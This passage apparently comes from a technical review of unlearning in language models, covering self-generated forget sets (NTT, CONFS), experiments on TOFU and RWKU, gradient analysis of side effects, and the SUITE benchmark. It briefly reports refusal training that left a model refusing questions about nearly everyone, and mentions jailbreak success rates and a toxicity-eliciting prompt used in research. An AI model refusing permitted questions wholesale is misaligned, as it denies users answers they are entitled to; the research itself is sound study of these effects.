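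### From central facts to peripheral ones

Yamashita and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each triplet about Jesus Christ was correct and, if so, how central it was to the concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rejected two triplets and judged the rest correct, which is 35 of 37 according to the paper's text but 31 of 33 according to its table.

The average score of the correct triplets falls from 4.8 in the first third of the printed list to 4.5 in the second and 3.5 in the last. Early entries include Jesus's mother and the place of the crucifixion, and a later entry, near the end, is that art has depicted him "in various forms throughout history". The researchers take the decline as a sign that the method removes the core of a concept before its periphery. They suggest that the program could use a run of peripheral triplets as a signal to stop.

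The list gives only weak support for that reading. It does not show the round in which each triplet first appeared, and a model that lists facts about a famous person would probably start with the best-known ones even without unlearning. The stopping rule could also fail the people who most need the method. For example, a politician may want only a minor arrest from twenty years ago removed, and that arrest may be peripheral to what the model has learned about them.

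Jesus Christ is also an unusually easy case. About 94 percent of the printed triplets are correct, far above the average for either model. But nine of the 33 triplets have the relation "miracles", so the list covers less than its length suggests. One of the two rejected triplets gives his father as Joseph, a point on which a historian and a theologian might well disagree. Dropping it leaves a gap in the forget set, because the model would probably still answer "Joseph" if a user asked for his father's name.

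### CONFS: recall, follow-up and repetition

In September 2026 Kim and colleagues published a method that tries to improve both coverage and precision. They call it CONFS, short for "confession to forget set". Unlike the NTT program, it finishes the forget set before any unlearning starts, and any standard objective can then use the result. Here is how it would treat Marta Oskelund, the invented glaciologist:

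1. The program gives the target model only her name and asks for everything it remembers about her. It does this five times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and pools the answers. One answer includes "Marta Oskelund is a Norwegian glaciologist who wrote *Blue Ice*."
2. GPT-4o turns each statement into triplets with her as the subject, under instructions to add nothing. This gives (Marta Oskelund, occupation, Norwegian glaciologist) and (Marta Oskelund, book, *Blue Ice*).
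3. GPT-4o splits any object that contains several facts, so "Norwegian glaciologist" becomes a nationality and an occupation.
4. GPT-4o looks for objects that could have details of their own. It picks out the book and suggests the year of publication, and the program asks the target model for the year. The model may answer "2009", or it may answer "UNKNOWN", in which case the program leaves the book alone.
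5. GPT-4o writes a question for each fact, such as "What is Marta Oskelund's occupation?". A fact with an extra detail gets two questions.
6. The target model answers each question five times, again with some randomness. A small model trained to detect contradictions estimates how likely it is that each answer contradicts the recorded one. The program keeps the question only if the average is below 0.7.

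The last step can keep a question even when most of the target model's answers disagree with the recorded one. Suppose the recorded year is 2009, and the small model gives 0 to an answer that agrees and 1 to an answer that does not. If the target model says 2009 twice and other years three times, the average is 3/5 = 0.6, and the question stays. The program drops it only when at least four of the five answers disagree. A threshold of 0.5 would require a majority of the answers to agree.

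Steps 1 and 4 address coverage. Because of the randomness, five requests can produce five different sets of memories. The follow-up questions draw out details that a general description tends to omit. For a TOFU author, the whole procedure takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, and the repeated answers in step 6 take the longest.

### The audit on twenty invented authors

Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on 20 authors from TOFU, using TOFU's question-answer pairs about them as an answer key of 400 facts. For each fact in the key, a program found the three most similar generated questions, and GPT-4o judged whether any of them stated the same fact, with both the attribute and its value matching. Recall is the share of the 400 facts that had a match. Precision is the share of generated questions that matched something in the key, whereas the NTT measure only required a triplet to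 be true. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

The comparison includes two simpler forget sets. To build the first, the researchers prompted a model to generate as many question-answer pairs about each author as it could. To build the second, they followed the RWKU benchmark's procedure, in which the model writes freely about the target.

| Forget set | Questions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
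|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall of question-answer pairs | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS without follow-up or repetition check | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| CONFS with follow-up only | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |

The RWKU-style set has 200 questions per author but matches fewer facts than any other set, partly because of its questions. One asks how the writing style of Jaime Vasquez, an invented crime writer, evolved over his career. A model can answer that at length without stating any facts from its training. The free-recall questions are much like those from CONFS, so the free-recall set's poor match is presumably due to its answers.

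Most of the gain within CONFS comes from the repetition check. It removed 457 of the 757 questions and nearly doubled the precision. Recall rose slightly, by about one fact out of 400, even though the check only removes questions. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o saw only the three most similar questions for each fact, so removing a useless one could let a matching question into the three.

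GPT-4o helped write the questions and also judged them, which could have favoured CONFS. But when Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o's writing role to two small open models, the F1 scores were still 0.382 and 0.373. Avoiding GPT-4o also matters in practice, because someone who asks a company to erase their data may not want that data sent to OpenAI.

### Why strict matching understates coverage

A recall of 0.378 means that CONFS missed about 249 of the 400 facts. Many of those misses are partly due to the scoring, which counts a fact in the key only if a single generated question covers all of it. Answers in TOFU often combine several facts, which CONFS deliberately splits up.

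One question in the key is about an author's full name and place of birth, and the answer is Rajeev Majumdar, born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS produced separate questions with the answers "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh", but neither matched, so the fact counted as missing. Kim and colleagues report that in more than half of the misses, the forget set contained at least one part of the answer. Counting those cases as found would raise recall to about 0.69 or higher.

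That figure would overstate the useful coverage. For another author, one of the matching parts is that his occupation is "author", which is true of everyone in TOFU. The question about Dhaka asks where Majumdar is located, and a model trained to stop answering it might still give his birthplace. The useful coverage lies between the two numbers, and only questioning the unlearned model could narrow the range.

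The default coverage of the NTT method on Mistral, 38.0 percent, is almost the same as the strict recall of CONFS, but this is a coincidence. The two methods were tested on different people, and an NTT test fact is much easier to match than a TOFU answer because it has one relation and one object. Nobody has run both methods on the same people with the same scoring.

### False statements that a model repeats

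A forget set has to deal with a model's beliefs, which can include false triplets that would be errors in an encyclopedia. Hu and colleagues note that "belief base" would describe their list just as accurately as "knowledge base". According to Giordano and colleagues, the facts extracted from GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, include the claim that the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco has two wings near its base. The wings are near the top. If the model made this claim whenever users asked, the claim would belong in a forget set for the building.

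The original model's check would probably keep such a claim, and a check by GPT-4o would probably remove it. That hardly matters for a building. But a checker that knew the truth would also have removed the murder accusation against the Norwegian man, the statement he most needed the model to stop making. Raising precision to 96 percent can therefore make a forget set worse for the people with the strongest complaints. The problem is obvious in TOFU because every author in TOFU is fictional, so a checker that accepted only true statements would leave their forget sets empty.

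Under Kim and colleagues' own rule, a false statement counts if the model keeps repeating it. The CONFS audit doesn't fully follow this rule, because it compares the questions with a key of what the researchers put into the model. A stable invention about an author therefore lowers precision as much as a random guess does. About 171 of the 300 questions in the final set match nothing in the key. Some of these may be stable false beliefs that the method is supposed to catch, but the researchers don't report how many.

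Random guesses should be left out because, as Kim and colleagues found, training against things a model never learned mostly damages its other knowledge. This may be why Llama did so much better with cleaner triplets. Still, a filter for repetition misses one kind of harm. If a model accuses the same man of fraud in one answer, theft in another and arson in a third, no single accusation would repeat often enough to pass the filter and enter the forget set, although every user who asked about him would read that he was a criminal.

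### Can a model check itself?

Mistral and Llama accepted so many false triplets in the NTT audit that there is little reason to trust a small model's judgement of whether its own statements are true. Repetition is a better test for this purpose because it depends only on whether the model gives the same answer again, not on its judgement. Giordano and Razniewski cite earlier work which found that more factual models tend to answer consistently, and that their consistent answers are sometimes wrong. This is much less of a problem for a forget set, which should include stable errors, than it would be for an encyclopedia meant to be accurate.

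Neither check can find a fact that the model never listed. Giordano and Razniewski got more stable lists by keeping only what appeared in several runs, but a forget set should first collect everything that appears in any run, as CONFS does with its five requests, and be filtered afterwards. Five requests may be too few for an obscure target. In the Babylon experiment, overlap between runs was lowest for entities too little known to have an entry in Wikidata. One run produced seven triplets about the Celestial Bull, a second run matched them, and the other eight produced none. A private person is probably closer to the Celestial Bull than to Hammurabi in how well known they are, so an empty list about such a person is poor evidence that the model has nothing to forget.

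## Controlled comparisons: which forget set works best

Self-generated forget sets leave out some facts and include others that the model never learned. An audit can count these mistakes but can't measure the harm they do, so Kim and colleagues made both mistakes on purpose to measure it. They use "forget-set misalignment" to mean any mismatch between a forget set and what the model has memorized.

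### Requested, omitted and never-learned facts

The researchers chose 20 TOFU authors as targets and used 15 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on ten of the 15, then put only five of those ten in the forget set. This gave them 100 facts of each of three kinds:

- requested facts, which the model had memorized and the forget set contained
- omitted facts, which the model had memorized but the forget set left out
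- never-learned facts, which the researchers kept out of the fine-tuning and could add to the forget set later

The model also learned 20 facts about each of the other 180 authors, which unlearning should leave alone.

The first run used gradient ascent on only the requested facts for 60 steps. The table shows the probability the model gave to the right answers, averaged over each answer's tokens.

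| Step | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The model forgot the omitted facts about an author hardly any faster than facts about other authors, which suggests that forgetting five facts about an author did little to help it forget the rest. The final gap between the two was 0.034, about a tenth of the gap between the requested facts and facts about other authors, and at step 24 it was reversed. Kim and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for this experiment, so even the 0.034 could be noise.

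Scores on the omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but the comparison with other authors in the last column shows that nearly all of this fall was general damage. Without that comparison, a tester could easily mistake it for forgetting that had spread to the rest of the person. Someone who asks a company to remove their address, without realizing that the model has also memorized their diagnosis, therefore can't count on the diagnosis being removed too.

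### Predicting side effects from two gradients

Kim and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. Let L_D be the average of −log p(answer|question) over a set of questions D, and let g_D be its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. A step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ + η g_F

where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on any set D changes by roughly its gradient times the movement:

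L_D(θ′) ≈ L_D(θ) + ⟨g_D, θ′ − θ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Since θ′ − θ = η g_F,

ΔL_D ≈ η ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_F = (3, 1) and η = 0.01. For a set with gradient (2, 0), the inner product with g_F is 6, so the loss rises by about 0.06. For a set with gradient (−1, 3), the inner product is −3 + 3 = 0, so the loss stays about the same. For the forget set itself, the inner product is the squared length of g_F, which is 10, so the loss rises by about 0.1.

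To separate targeted forgetting from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the change on the other authors. With q for the requested facts, o for the omitted facts and r for the other authors,

targeted effect ≈ η (⟨g_q, g_q⟩ − ⟨g_q, g_r⟩)

spread to the rest of the person ≈ η (⟨g_q, g_o⟩ − ⟨g_q, g_r⟩)

They recalculated the targeted effect and the spread at every step. The targeted effect rose sharply, while the spread stayed near zero. Gradient ascent on the requested facts affected an omitted fact about the same author no more than a fact about someone else.

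The formula covers one small step and ignores curvature, so it can't predict the whole run. It does agree with the measured probabilities, though.

### Damage from facts the model never learned

In the second run, the researchers added the never-learned facts, which made up half of the resulting forget set. The table compares the probabilities after 60 steps. The original model scored 0.058 on "Real authors", TOFU's separate test about actual writers.

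| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Other authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.063 |
| Requested and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 | 0.004 |

The second run lowered the score on the requested facts slightly further than the first run and did far more damage. The extra forgetting doesn't explain the damage. At step 48, the second run's score on the requested facts was 0.350, still above the first run's final score of 0.312, but its score on other authors had already fallen to 0.435. The score on the omitted facts also fell a long way, but again only about as far as the score on facts about unrelated people.

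The two halves of the forget set are the same size, so its gradient is the average of theirs. With n for the never-learned facts, the formula becomes

ΔL_r ≈ (η/2) ⟨g_q, g_r⟩ + (η/2) ⟨g_n, g_r⟩

The second term was much larger than the first throughout the run. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that an update against a memorized fact mostly changes whatever produces that fact, while an update against a fact the model never learned has nothing specific to remove, so it changes the model's general abilities instead.

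Gradient length is probably another, simpler reason. Under gradient ascent, less probable answers have longer gradients. At the start, the model gives a memorized answer a probability of about 0.995, so its gradient is very short. A never-learned answer is less probable, so its longer gradient can have a larger inner product with g_r even if its direction is no closer to that of g_r.

NPO wouldn't remove the problem, because it scales each update according to the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability. That ratio starts at 1 for every answer, whether or not the model memorized it.

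### Four forget sets for the same twenty authors

The main experiment, which used realistic forget sets, started from a model that had learned all 20 question-answer pairs about every TOFU author. Kim and colleagues removed 20 of these authors with four forget sets. One was the true data, TOFU's own questions and answers. The other three were the free-recall, RWKU-style and CONFS sets from their audit.

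In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) describe RWKU as generating forget texts in a single pass through manually written prompts. They suspect that this captures only a narrow part of what a model has learned.

The table gives averages over three runs. "Overlap" is the share of the reference answer that the model reproduces. A good forget set gives low scores for the targets and high scores for the others.

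| Objective and forget set | Targets, probability | Targets, overlap | Others, probability | Others, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Gradient ascent: true data | 0.303 | 0.542 | 0.331 | 0.566 |
| Gradient ascent: free recall | 0.540 | 0.837 | 0.527 | 0.784 |
| Gradient ascent: RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Gradient ascent: CONFS | 0.372 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 0.847 |
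| NPO: true data | 0.318 | 0.519 | 0.353 | 0.540 |
| NPO: free recall | 0.562 | 0.632 | 0.454 | 0.460 |
| NPO: RWKU-style | 0.634 | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.612 |
| NPO: CONFS | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.620 |

Only CONFS made the model forget the targets much more than the other authors. With the free-recall and RWKU-style sets, correct answers about the other authors were no more probable than correct answers about the targets, so there was no selective forgetting.

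The true data did hardly any better, even though Kim and colleagues call it the gold standard. Using it only applies the same crude objectives to the right facts, which falls short of the retraining ideal. TOFU's answers are full sentences in a similar style for every author, so penalizing them may also penalize the style, whereas many CONFS answers are a word or two. The results for gradient difference, which adds a retain term, fit this explanation. With it, the true data left a probability of 0.448 for the targets and 0.843 for the others, a wider gap than with CONFS (0.521 and 0.781), although CONFS still did better on overlap. The length of training may matter too, since gradient ascent on TOFU's own questions had been selective in the 60-step experiment.

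CONFS did worse than the true data on the truth ratio, another of TOFU's measures. This ratio compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and a higher score on the targets should mean that the model distinguishes them less well. The original model scored 0.513. Gradient ascent on the true data raised this to 0.592, but gradient ascent on CONFS lowered it to 0.467. NPO gave similar results (0.613 with the true data and 0.473 with CONFS). So CONFS made the right answers much less probable without weakening the model's preference for them over wrong ones. The truth ratio matters more than overlap for judging whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped stating it.

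The choice of forget set made almost no difference under refusal training, the fourth objective. With CONFS, overlap fell to 0.030 for the targets and 0.023 for the others, which means the model refused to answer questions about nearly everyone.

Kim and colleagues applied their gradient analysis to the three self-generated sets to check whether never-learned facts, meaning facts absent from TOFU's data about the author, explain the ranking. The cosine measures how closely the directions of two gradients match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The loss on other authors was 0.45 before unlearning.

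| Forget set | Never-learned share | Cosine with other authors' gradient | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The cosines show that length alone doesn't explain the damage, because the never-learned facts in the worst set pushed in nearly the same direction as facts about other authors. The damage also rises with the share of never-learned facts in a set. But there are only three sets, and they also differ in wording and size. The RWKU-style set has 4,000 questions and CONFS has 300, so if the researchers trained on each for the same number of passes, the larger set produced about 13 times as many updates.

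The spread of forgetting to omitted facts was again close to zero for all three sets. CONFS therefore seems to work because it omits fewer facts and includes fewer invented ones, not because forgetting one fact makes the model forget others.

Kim and colleagues also tried CLEAR, a version of TOFU with pictures of the invented authors, on a model that accepts images. It is a weak test because the original model's overlap on the target questions was only 0.402. Gradient ascent lowered this to 0.322 with CONFS (standard deviation 0.022) and 0.355 with free recall (standard deviation 0.029), which are too close to distinguish clearly.

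### Ten real people

No list exists of what the model learned about real people, so Kim and colleagues could compare CONFS only with RWKU's own forget set. They removed the first ten of the benchmark's 200 people from the model, one at a time. The scores again measure overlap with the right answers, and "neighbours" are questions about closely related knowledge.

| Objective and forget set | Fill-in-the-blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbours, direct questions |
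|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.523 |
| Gradient ascent: RWKU | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.347 |
| Gradient ascent: CONFS | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.354 |
| NPO: RWKU | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.350 |
| NPO: CONFS | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.355 |
| Refusal training: RWKU | 0.454 | 0.525 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| Refusal training: CONFS | 0.433 | 0.368 | 0.502 | 0.488 |

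With gradient ascent and NPO, the results for CONFS and the RWKU set are best read as a tie, although Kim and colleagues write that CONFS consistently does better. CONFS improved no target score by more than 0.005, and some of their standard deviations on TOFU were ten times that size. They give no error bars for this comparison.

The two sets tied even though their questions are very different. For Donald Trump, CONFS includes a question about how many times he has been married, while the RWKU-style set includes one about how his use of social media affected his relationship with the press. On TOFU, essay questions like the second one produced a poor forget set. They may have done no harm here because a small model has learned far more about Trump than about an invented crime writer, so its essays contain more learned facts and fewer inventions. It is also possible that both sets had already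 brought the scores so low that neither could do much better than the other.

Refusal training is the exception. RWKU's set barely changed the score on direct questions, while CONFS lowered it to 0.368. A model that learns to refuse essay questions may still answer short ones, and the CONFS questions are much more like the test questions. Refusal training with CONFS also lowered the score on neighbours from 0.523 in the original model to 0.488, so some refusals probably spread to other subjects.

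The strong evidence for CONFS therefore comes from fictional people whose facts the model learned during brief fine-tuning. A real person who asks to be removed from a model might get the same benefit if the model has learned only a little about them and tends to make up the rest, but the people in RWKU are too famous to test this.

### Self-written texts about a subject

Other researchers have used self-generated text to remove subjects and abilities. Their experiments help answer whether text is better for unlearning because the model wrote it, but they can't show whether a list of facts about a person is complete.

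Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, used a language model to write textbook-style forget sets for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels. Given the subject's name, the model lists ten subfields. It then writes 20 bullet points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It writes five chapters for each bullet point, and a program splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

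GPT-4o-mini usually wrote the textbooks, but in one experiment the researchers also had Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B write them, for themselves and for each other. The unlearning method was representation rerouting, which changes how a model processes the forget texts internally. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model still answered correctly; guessing would give about 25%.

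| Writer of the forget texts | Mistral-7B unlearned | Llama3-8B unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 49.4 | 53.1 |

Llama3 forgot least when trained on the textbook it wrote itself, which is evidence against a model's own text having a special advantage. Llama3's textbook was also the least effective on Mistral, which suggests that the quality of the writing mattered more than which model wrote it. Mistral, however, did best with its own text. It also kept more of its general knowledge, scoring 57.8 percent on MMLU compared with 47.7 percent after training on GPT-4o-mini's textbook. For Harry Potter, both models scored close to random guessing regardless of which writer's texts they were trained on.

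The Harry Potter results also show that the original documents aren't always the best forget set. When Zhu and colleagues used ELM, the method based on expert and novice prefixes, to remove the novels from Mistral, the model's quiz score fell from 71.7 to 53.9 percent with excerpts from the books and to 36.0 percent with the synthetic textbook. Quiz questions about the story are closer to a textbook about the wizarding world than to a page of dialogue. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tried many settings for each forget set and reported the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability. Two pairs of rows in their Harry Potter results also have identical scores but different overall ratings, so at least two rows must be wrong. The figures above come from other rows.

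In five of six biosecurity comparisons, texts chosen by experts worked better than the textbook generated by GPT-4o-mini, so synthetic text, though convenient, didn't fully replace expert selection on that subject.

### Self-written texts for behaviours and abilities

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie and colleagues removed toxic language, the ability to pick out people's names in a text, and the ability to write code. Finding names is a general skill, and a model that loses it may still contain all the facts it had learned about a person such as Sibelius.

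For toxicity and code, the program searches for an instruction that makes the model produce relevant and varied examples of the unwanted behaviour. The best instruction for toxicity was "generate a response that is toxic and insulting". The researchers then train a small add-on to the model's weights on the resulting texts. Adding it would make the model more toxic, so they subtract it.

To make the comparison between self-written and outside texts fairer, the researchers adjusted the amount subtracted until forgetting was roughly equal. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The original Llama3-8B had a perplexity of 7.2.

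| Ability removed and source of texts | Remaining ability | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, outside texts | 0.325 | Perplexity 10.4 |
| Toxicity, self-written from the same prompts | 0.342 | Perplexity 7.8 |
| Finding people's names, outside texts | 0.248 | 0.228 on other entity types |
| Finding people's names, self-written | 0.247 | 0.280 on other entity types |

Self-written text did less damage in both cases. The toxicity comparison slightly favors it, since the model that unlearned from self-written text stayed a little more toxic. In the name task, both sources did serious damage relative to the original model, which averaged about 0.464 on the other entity types. The full method, which alternates subtraction with training on a retain set, repaired most of that damage.

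The search for instructions needs a program that scores relevance automatically, such as one that rates toxicity. No such program exists for judging whether a statement about a private person matches what the model memorized, which limits how much of the method could be used to remove information about people.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, give up on choosing what to forget. They specify what to keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and train the model to forget everything else that it generates. Let p be the model's distribution over texts of T tokens, V the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and u the uniform distribution, which gives every text the probability V^(−T). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

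KL(p‖u) = E[log p(x) − log u(x)] = E[log p(x)] + T log V

where E is the average over texts x drawn from the model. Rearranging gives the forgetting loss:

E[log p(x)] = KL(p‖u) − T log V

A KL divergence can't be negative, so this loss has a minimum, which the model reaches when it gives every token equal probability, whereas the loss for gradient ascent on a fixed text has no lower bound.

The method works well for a narrow purpose. With medicine as the subject to keep, the success rate of jailbreaks seeking harmful answers from a small Llama model fell from about 52 percent to 0.3 percent or less. Unlearning on 40,000 listed examples of harmful text left the rate above 20 percent. The model's medical score barely changed, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 13.1 to 0.5 percent, as expected from a method that tries to make the model forget almost everything.

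Sasaki and colleagues report that self-generated text produced stronger forgetting than passages from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large collection of training text. More varied text also worked better. Jailbreaks succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the text was sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words, and almost never at a temperature of 2.0. The NTT method uses greedy decoding, which gives the least variety, but covering a single person takes less variety than covering everything outside medicine.

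The evidence for using a model's own text is mixed. Such text did better than ready-made outside text in these last two studies, but it showed no consistent advantage in the textbook experiment, the only one that changed the writer while keeping the recipe the same.

### How 40 percent coverage could remove every fact

The results from Kim and colleagues seem to contradict those from NTT. In Kim's experiment, the model retained facts left out of the forget set about as well as facts about strangers. In NTT's, EdgeAcc for the target fell to zero even though the triplets covered only about 40 percent of the test facts, so the model also failed on the facts they didn't cover.

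The most important difference is that Yamashita and colleagues also train against descriptions of the target, and coverage excludes the facts in those descriptions. A fact missing from the triplets can therefore still be in the forget set, whereas Kim and colleagues kept their omitted facts out of the forget set. The NTT ablation supports this explanation, since the sentence loss alone reduced EdgeAcc to 0 on Mistral and 4.0 percent on Llama.

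But the sentence loss can't be the whole answer. With the triplet loss alone, Mistral lost 76.1 percent of the target's facts. If the triplets in that run covered 38 percent of the facts, as in the full method, at least 38 of those 76 points must have come from unlisted facts. That means Mistral lost more than 60 percent of the unlisted facts. For Llama, the same calculation gives a minimum of about a third. General damage can't account for this, because with the triplet loss alone Mistral lost only 4.1 percent of its facts about other people, and Llama only 7.6 percent.

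Much higher coverage in the triplet-only runs could be another explanation. Those runs continued until the model had no acceptable triplets left, so they may have collected more facts. But for general damage to explain the remaining forgetting, coverage would have had to reach about 75 percent on Mistral and 59 percent on Llama, and Yamashita and colleagues don't report coverage for those runs. If coverage was lower, forgetting spread from listed to unlisted facts about the same person, which Kim and colleagues failed to find.

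General damage explains part of the full method's zero result, particularly on Llama, which lost 30 percent of its facts about other people. Mistral lost 16 percent, far too little to explain the removal of most of what the triplets missed. Training length also matters. NTT tried different numbers of rounds for each target, up to 50, and reported the best result. Kim and colleagues stopped after 60 steps, when even the requested facts still had an average probability of 0.312.

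The NTT program generates new triplets from the current model each round, whereas Kim and colleagues used a fixed list. This difference can't directly explain the loss of facts that never appeared in any triplet, because the coverage figure already includes the triplets from every round. But regeneration could help indirectly. Each round penalizes more continuations of the target's name, including ordinary words such as "was" and "is" that begin many different facts. Kim and colleagues penalized answers to particular questions, which is less likely to affect what follows the name in general.

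The kind of knowledge may also matter. Most of what a model learns about a real person comes from passages that mention several facts together, so unlearning one fact might weaken others. Kim and colleagues instead taught their model each fact in a separate question and answer. NTT also reached zero on invented TOFU authors, but the researchers had fine-tuned those models on passages that each joined four answers, and they report no coverage figure. That result therefore doesn't rule this explanation out.

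*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) gives some general support for the idea that a forget set can work without being complete. It tested NPO and another method on forget texts that were partly masked, rewritten or watermarked, and forgetting still worked fairly well. The paper suggests that a few essential cues may matter more than the amount of text or its exact wording. However, masking part of a text is different from leaving out a fact entirely.

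The sentence loss is the best-supported explanation, though some real spread between facts probably contributes too. A direct test would choose some facts about a real person, delete them from both the triplets and the descriptions in every round, and compare their survival with that of facts about other people. Nobody appears to have run this test. The NTT zeros can't replace it when a person's most sensitive fact is unusual, because a fact missing from the triplets and descriptions could easily be missing from the test questions too.

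## Tests by questioning: what an unlearned model still reveals

Yamashita and colleagues reduced NodeAcc and EdgeAcc to zero on one set of masked Wikipedia passages and one set of sentence patterns. Other researchers have since built broader tests by asking for the same fact in other words, in the opposite direction, or without the target's name. Models that pass a narrow test often fail these broader ones.

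### What a finite list of questions can establish

One revealing answer is enough to prove that a model can still produce a fact, but testers can't rule this out from a hundred answers that reveal nothing. Suppose a tester draws 100 questions at random from those that users will later ask about a person, and the model reveals nothing. A model that leaks something in 3 percent of its answers would pass this test with probability 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05, so the result only just rules out a leak rate of 3 percent. At that rate, the model would leak something in about 300 of its answers to 10,000 user questions.

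Real test questions are usually worse than a random sample, because researchers write them from the same facts as the forget set, often in the same style. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Erasure Illusion* that a complete test would need questions on everything someone could infer from the deleted text. They consider writing such a test as hard as unlearning itself.

The problem is greatest when the test repeats the training examples, since a model can then pass by avoiding only those examples. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that accept pictures as well as text, in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* The models forgot less on questions kept out of training than on the training questions, and the gap was much larger for questions with pictures than for text-only questions.

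How much a model appears to have forgotten can depend heavily on the form of the question. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), one of their nine methods, trains a model so that the texts it should forget produce random signals inside the network. It cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 88.8 to 2.5 percent on new questions with pictures of the forgotten concepts, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent on text-only questions about them.

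### Three ways to ask for one fact

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) around four targets. These are the Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart in 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement that gave others control of her affairs. Each target has 25 single facts, and each fact has three kinds of question:

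- A direct question names the target, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the target, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question leaves the name out and describes the target instead, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

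Direct questions test edge unlearning, and reverse questions test node unlearning. Read literally, the NTT definition doesn't cover indirect questions, because neither the question about January 1986 nor the answer "73 seconds" names the Challenger. That answer still counts as a failure in SUITE.

Every question also has ten rewordings and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so that a model couldn't pass by learning one writer's style. A third language model judges the answers, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no answer reveals it.

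This rule is much stricter than averaging over the wordings. If each of 16 wordings had an independent 5 percent chance of drawing out a fact, the average would be 5 percent, but the chance that at least one wording drew it out would be 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 percent.

### Direct questions miss most of what remains

Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with the design of an older benchmark, LKF, whose forget set is almost entirely direct questions. To keep the facts the same, they cut the Challenger part of SUITE down to match that design, with only direct questions in the forget set and five related subjects in the retain set. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on each version and tested it with the full set of SUITE questions.

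The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts the model still revealed, so one fact equals 4 percentage points. The number before each arrow is for the older design, and the number after it is for SUITE's own training data. The last column shows the share of correct answers on questions the model should still be able to answer.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Other knowledge |
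|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

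NPO here includes a retain term. PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimization. JensUn trains the model to refuse, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version.

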